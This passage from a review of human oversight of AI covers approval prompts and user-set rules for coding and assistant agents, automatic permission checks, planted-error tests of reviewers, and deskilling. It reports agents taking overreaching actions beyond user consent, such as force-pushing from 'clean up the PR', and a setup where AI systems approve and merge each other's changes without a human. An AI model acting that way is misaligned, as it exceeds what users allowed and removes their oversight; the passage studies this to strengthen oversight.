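| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved, when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model check, but this difference was not statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40%, but the estimate of time saved was too uncertain to show a real saving. Rules might save time over many days, because people set them only once.

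The rules themselves blocked few overreaching actions, because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Of the group's 245 overreaching actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the person, who approved 133. So a person had just approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the $35 ride to the airport that the user needed. "Never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never" for private information. Both of the assistant's actions in that category overreached, so a ban would have blocked nothing necessary, but people couldn't know that when they set the rule. If all 35 had chosen "never" for that category, the group would have blocked 54% of overreaching actions,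 about the same as the group with the model check.

It is harder to explain why people with rules approved more when asked, which they did for all seven actions. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but that can't account for the group's lower blocking rate overall. Perhaps people who had just set rules assumed that anything dangerous had already been dealt with. Yan didn't ask for their reasons. Even people's stated preferences had limited influence. In 56 cases, a person had said before the task that the assistant should never take that kind of action, but then set an "ask" rule. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

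Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. That could have biased the comparison, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random. A more serious limitation is that the decisions had no real consequences. The four categories were also very broad, and people might be more willing to commit to a rule such as "never spend more than $50". Yan suggests letting the software propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. The user would have to confirm each rule, which partly answers the objection that repeated clicks are poor evidence of what someone wants.

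The model check was better at catching overreaching actions than the people it was helping. It referred all seven to them for approval, along with three necessary actions, and they approved 46% of the overreaching ones. If it had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every overreach, but it would also have blocked the necessary actions and left the user without a ride to the airport. These results come from one set of 18 decisions, so they show the trade-off better than they predict how a real product would perform.

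### Does the person still have control?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that too many approval requests make people less safe, because frustrated users approve carelessly or bypass the prompts. If so, replacing a request with an automatic check loses little protection and lets the person spend that attention on setting limits and reviewing plans and finished work. A rule that forbids an agent to send data outside the company, for example, applies to every later attempt, including those made overnight.

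Anthropic's figures support this argument. On its 52 real cases, the second stage blocked about 89% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. By comparison, the people in Yan's study who had to approve or refuse each action stopped about 60% of overreaching ones, and Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The gap is large, although the tests differed in many ways.

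The best argument for asking the user is that only the user knows what they meant. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out information that no model can supply, however capable it is. Anthropic's own test supports this. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred consent, which the user could quickly have confirmed or denied. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

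The same paper's argument from industry practice is now weaker. In its April 2026 survey, none of the 21 products relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, and the paper took this as a sign that developers had found people more reliable. Four months later, Anthropic made such a check its default. The paper's argument about missing information doesn't depend on industry practice.

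Many users will never open the settings, so the vendor sets their limits. In March, Anthropic's default rules blocked an agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that everyone works from. The current defaults allow it. The change may be sensible, but it moved the limit for people who had never chosen one. Yan's participants could set their own limits but mostly put off the decision. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so users may not notice if they lose control.

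Automatic approvals can accumulate too. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that an AI reviewer's approval can now count toward the number a project requires before it accepts a change. This setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. By default, Claude Code's check blocks the agent from merging a change that no human has approved. An organisation that turned on GitHub's setting and relaxed Claude Code's check could have one AI system write a change, another approve it and a third allow the merge.

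Whether the automatic check moves control elsewhere or removes it depends partly on how carefully the user reviewed prompts before. The check is probably a gain for someone who approved every prompt without reading it, but Anthropic itself calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who read them all. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

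A check could also prompt the user for approval whenever it detects a danger and there is only indirect evidence of consent. The fast filter flags 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, which would be too many to send to users. But OpenAI's example had only three interruptions in 10,000 actions. Ten times as many would be 30, which a user might still read.

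## Testing whether review works and keeping reviewers skilled

A reviewer who sees only 30 prompts in 10,000 actions can still approve actions they should reject. To find out how often that happens, someone has to compare the reviewer's decisions with the correct answers and calculate two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs they override.

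The hypothetical reviewer in the first section overrode 20 of a tool's 50 wrong answers and 30 of its 950 right ones. Suppose a colleague checks the same 1,000 cases and overrides 40 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the colleague is much better at the job.

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a reviewer's skill from their readiness to object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The measure of skill is called *sensitivity*, or *d*′:

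*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who overrides right and wrong answers equally often has a *d*′ of zero. The *decision threshold* is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a lower threshold means the reviewer needs less evidence before overriding.

| | Overrides | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | Threshold | Right after review |
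|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 50 | 40% | 3.2% | 1.60 | 1.06 | 940 |
| The colleague | 50 | 80% | 1.1% | 3.15 | 0.73 | 980 |
| The reviewer, after a warning to be more suspicious | 168 | 70% | 14% | 1.60 | 0.28 | 852 |

In the last row, the warning changes only the threshold. The reviewer catches 15 more errors but also spoils about 100 more right answers. To raise *d*′, the reviewer would need better evidence, more time or more skill.

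The best threshold depends on how common and how harmful errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for it. In simplified form, a reviewer should override only when what they see is at least *β* times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one, where

*β* = (share of answers that are right / share that are wrong) × (harm of a wrong override / harm of a missed error)

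For a tool that is right 95% of the time, *β* is 19 if a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the reviewer with a *d*′ of 1.60 would then do best to catch only 15% of errors, which would raise the number of right answers out of 1,000 from 950 to about 954. If a missed error did 19 times as much harm as a wrong override, the same reviewer should catch 79% of errors and accept a false-alarm rate of 21%. If an organisation doesn't tell reviewers how it weighs the two mistakes, each reviewer has to guess.

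Interfaces can also shift the threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI will miss such shifts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a large one in AI reviewers. They asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught over 99% of the bad recommendations. But as the account of how the recommendation was made became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A test using only bad recommendations would have missed this. The two most advanced models barely changed.

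### Planting errors

Measuring both rates requires cases with known answers. A hospital can have experts re-read a random sample of scans, but this works poorly when errors are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an expert would have to re-examine about 100,000 commands to find 100 dangerous ones, so it is quicker to plant dangerous commands among the real ones.

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or shows an entire bag that doesn't exist. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the system's introduction in the United States, where the software recorded each screener's responses and officials collected them every three months. Planted images also give screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise almost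 never get. People who rarely see a threat become less willing to report one, so the extra images help keep screeners alert.

Judging one person takes many planted errors. A screener who catches seven out of ten could plausibly have a true hit rate from about 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. At two planted scans a day, a hospital would need 50 working days to collect 100 results for one radiologist. With very few planted errors, a reviewer may catch them all, and *d*′ then can't be calculated because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to add half to the number caught and one to the number planted, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 out of six, or 92%.

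*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results, using a large, representative library of threats, and allowing for differences in difficulty. A knife seen edge-on in a cluttered bag, for example, is harder to spot than one lying flat in an empty bag. A representative set of AI errors is harder to build, because people can only plant the kinds of errors they have thought of. To test for errors of omission, a hospital could remove the CT tool's outline of a confirmed bleed from an old scan and see whether the radiologist still finds the bleed.

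The extra reading is minor, at two scans in 200. A more serious risk, as AESIA warned, is that somebody may act on a planted error. Airport software can reveal the fake as soon as the screener has decided, but a hospital would have to withdraw a false finding before it reached the patient's doctor. An AI agent is easier to test safely if the software displays a dangerous command but cannot run it, as in Anthropic's experiment.

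Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If a programmer would otherwise see a dangerous command about once every ten working days, planting one a day makes such commands 11 times as common. The programmer will probably become more suspicious, which may be welcome, but the measured hit rate won't apply to colleagues who get no planted commands. The false-alarm rate may also rise, so the organisation has to keep measuring it.

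In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting errors, which they call "canaries", and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to override anything doubtful, which would improve their scores on planted errors but make their real decisions worse.

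Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of whether reviewers catch errors. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias, but neither shows that anyone catches errors. Tests do, but they require expertise in running studies, and their results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after the AI or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using a test where a checklist doesn't give a clear result. That would save money, but a company that easily passes a poor checklist would never be tested.

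### What logs can show

Logs are cheaper than planted errors because most review software can collect them anyway. Nearly every pattern in them has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Pattern in the log | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides become rarer | The reviewer has stopped checking | The AI has improved |
| Reviews become faster | The reviewer is skimming | The reviewer has learned where to look |
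| The reviewer opens fewer sources | The reviewer trusts the summary too much | The summary now includes the relevant passage |
| One reviewer overrides more than others | That reviewer is too suspicious | That reviewer gets harder cases |

Mitchell and colleagues propose combining these signals. For example, a manager could look for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns are good reasons to investigate, but a manager can't calculate a hit rate from them without knowing the right answers.

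Decision times are most informative when they are very short. A reviewer who approves a forty-line command in half a second hasn't read it. A four-minute approval is harder to interpret because the reviewer may have read every line or been interrupted.

### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* combined logs with known answers. Its 36 participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions, each of which had to pass a set of automatic tests before they could submit it. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, meaning one that the tests didn't catch. In one task, code meant to calculate a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

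Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. The researchers traced where the rest of the checking failed:

| Stage | Defects that reached it |
|---|---|
| The programmer did some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the defect | 30 |
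| The programmer fixed it | 26, plus two found in other ways |

A log of whether the reviewer ran an extra check would have shown 92% compliance. Most failures came from checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five cases, the programmer had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

Confidence was no better as a guide. Participants had rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 missed defects with a confidence rating. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when the researchers compared each rating with the same person's usual one, so a manager can't use them to rank reviewers.

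People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so requiring everyone to spend ten minutes on each task wouldn't necessarily help them find more defects. Eye movements and heart measurements weren't reliable signs of good checking.

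Other tasks contained a defect that visibly failed the tests. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after one of these tasks, and one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The drop fits the junior doctors' accounts of old habits returning after a mistake, but the second figure comes from only six people, and the defects varied in difficulty. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Overall, they did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

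The improvement between rounds was clearer. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been right, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks addressed the right risk, though they didn't check more often. This is encouraging for training that shows people their results. However, participants may have improved because they realised there were traps, as one reported, and the study had no comparison group without feedback.

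Participants who described themselves as advanced programmers also resolved more silent defects (57%) than intermediate programmers (39%) or beginners (17%). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The advanced and beginner groups had only six or seven people each, but the pattern is worrying if people who delegate their work gradually become worse at it.

### Losing the skill to check

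Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automation can erode the skills of the people who supervise it. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps them in practice, but leaves them to step in when it fails. As the automation improves, they get less practice and are less prepared for the rare cases that need them.

Research on pilots supports a version of this argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which pilots' manual flying skills stayed largely intact. However, the pilots had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

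In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after (95% confidence interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

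*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a specialist's review of the study, points out several problems. The two groups of patients differed, and adjusting for known differences may not have accounted for all of them. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they were busier in the later months, they could have found less without losing any skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* reported that its search had found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study.

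A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates below aren't directly comparable between countries.

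| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The tool also didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. For the less experienced doctors, two years of extra practice could have hidden a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

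People who are still learning may never develop a skill if AI does the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this *never-skilling* and distinguishes it from *deskilling*, the loss of an ability, and *mis-skilling*, learning the AI's mistakes. The evidence for never-skilling is stronger because some of it comes from randomised experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and Dumbalska (2026) ran trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. People did better with AI, but afterwards did worse without it and gave up more often. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI were weaker at reading and debugging code than those without, particularly if they had used it passively.

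How people use the tool seems to matter a great deal. In a school mathematics experiment described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), students with unrestricted AI help later did worse alone, but a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards, although the study followed only six doctors and relied on existing records.

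### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent does the searching, comparing and planning that used to exercise a person's judgment. The person then approves actions that arrive faster than anyone can follow, and gets worse at judging them. Developers may also use those approvals to train the next system. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such outputs, and the next reviewer will find errors harder to spot.

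They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but argue that reading an explanation critically takes the skills that are weakening, and that no interface can fix an excessive workload. The third is that well-aligned AI won't need oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on the approvals of inattentive people is a poor way to build them.

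The replies are reasonable, but the central claim goes further than the evidence. Most of the studies concern people who use AI to do a task, not people whose job is to check its work. Someone who tests an agent's code for missing refunds is still practising programming. The studies support the narrower claim that people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when they approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That is unsurprising when a machine does much of the writing, and it doesn't show a lasting loss.

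*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* raises a different doubt, that people are often more capable with AI than they were before it, even if they have become less capable without it. A hospital that will always have the tool might accept that loss of unaided skill if its doctors can still catch the tool's errors. The colonoscopy studies measured unaided detection, which is only indirect evidence of whether doctors can do this. Unaided detection matters when the tool fails to highlight a growth, but it is less informative about whether a doctor would reject a false alarm. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and don't show that it has happened.

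### Training, practice and staffing

General AI training is a weak remedy by itself, since physicians with 20 hours of it still did much worse when their AI advice contained errors. Training on planted errors with quick feedback has better support, because the programmers improved between rounds. It should also teach people what to test, since the programmers' most common failure was running a check that couldn't have exposed the defect.

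Mitchell and colleagues recommend that experts regularly do their work without AI. With real patients, this can cause harm. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about eight more of every 100 examinations with AI, so a day of working without it would probably mean some missed polyps. Radiologists can more safely practise on old scans with confirmed diagnoses, and the results would also show whether their unaided skill was declining. Programmers could likewise practise by fixing an old bug whose solution is recorded.

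They also propose rotating reviewers between assisted and unassisted work. The Polish doctors were in effect already doing this, because after the tool arrived they examined some patients with it and others without. If their decline was real, alternating didn't prevent it. Rotating reviewers to a different kind of work may still relieve boredom, but there is little evidence that it preserves skill.

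Airports have long limited screeners' workload, though without a strong scientific basis. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes, with an initial drop of about 2%. A hospital should find its own limit rather than copy either number. It could plant errors at different times in a shift and at different reading speeds, and set the limit where the hit rate starts to fall.

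Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious improvement, but it depends on what happens when the two disagree. Take two people with the same rates as the hypothetical reviewer, who judge the 1,000 cases independently:

| Rule | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 of 50 | 30 of 950 | 940 |
| Override if either objects | 32 | 59 | 923 |
| Override only if both object | 8 | 1 | 957 |

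The second rule suits cases where a missed error is far worse than a wrong override, and the third suits cases where a wrong override is far worse. A discussion between the two reviewers could do better than either rule, since one may have noticed something the other missed. But if both have seen the AI's answer first, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and the second reviewer adds less than one would expect from these figures. A hospital that can't afford two readers for every scan could have a second person read a random sample without the AI, which would also help estimate both error rates.

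Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approval. This is feasible in a bank, where the person who checks a loan needn't be the one with a sales target. It is much harder when a programmer supervises a coding agent, because the programmer wants the task finished and is usually the only person watching. A colleague can review the finished code, but by then the agent has run its commands.

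### Designing a job people can do well

Even skilled reviewers may stop trying if the job is dull or its purpose is unclear. The researchers behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* held four workshops with computer scientists and psychologists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to regrade everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They then designed paper versions of a better interface. The researchers combined these ideas with a general theory of satisfying work to produce 12 considerations:

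| Consideration | Example, mostly from the workshops |
|---|---|
| 1. Variety of skills | Put odd or ambiguous answers in a separate list |
| 2. Meaningful contribution | Let reviewers find students just below the pass mark |
| 3. Understanding the AI | Show its confidence and its grading policy |
| 4. Understanding the role | Remove an edit button that tempts reviewers to regrade everything |
| 5. Feedback | Show how many students passed because of a correction |
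| 6. Choice of timing | Let reviewers plan their own work if nothing is urgent |
| 7. Choice of method | Offer single answers, the grading policy or overall statistics |
| 8. Relationship to peers | Make it easy to discuss unusual answers with colleagues |
| 9. Relationship to those affected | Let reviewers send students comments |
| 10. Relationship to the AI | Take care with a human-like appearance, which may invite overreliance |
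| 11. Manageable workload | Add filters, a progress bar and a reminder of time spent |
| 12. No conflicting roles | Let reviewers ask the AI to regrade instead of grading themselves |

Some of the workshop designs conflict. Making the effect on students more vivid can give reviewers' work meaning, but it can also overload them and make them feel responsible for every grade. Some participants said they would finish the checking at weekends. The workshops produced ideas about what reviewers want but didn't test whether any of the designs helped people catch more errors.

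The last consideration is the most debatable. Participants liked the clear division between their job and the AI's, and one group wanted to correct grades only by asking the AI to try again. That could save a lot of work when the AI has misunderstood a question and made the same mistake on 30 papers. But if the AI repeats the wrong grade, the reviewer needs a way to change it.
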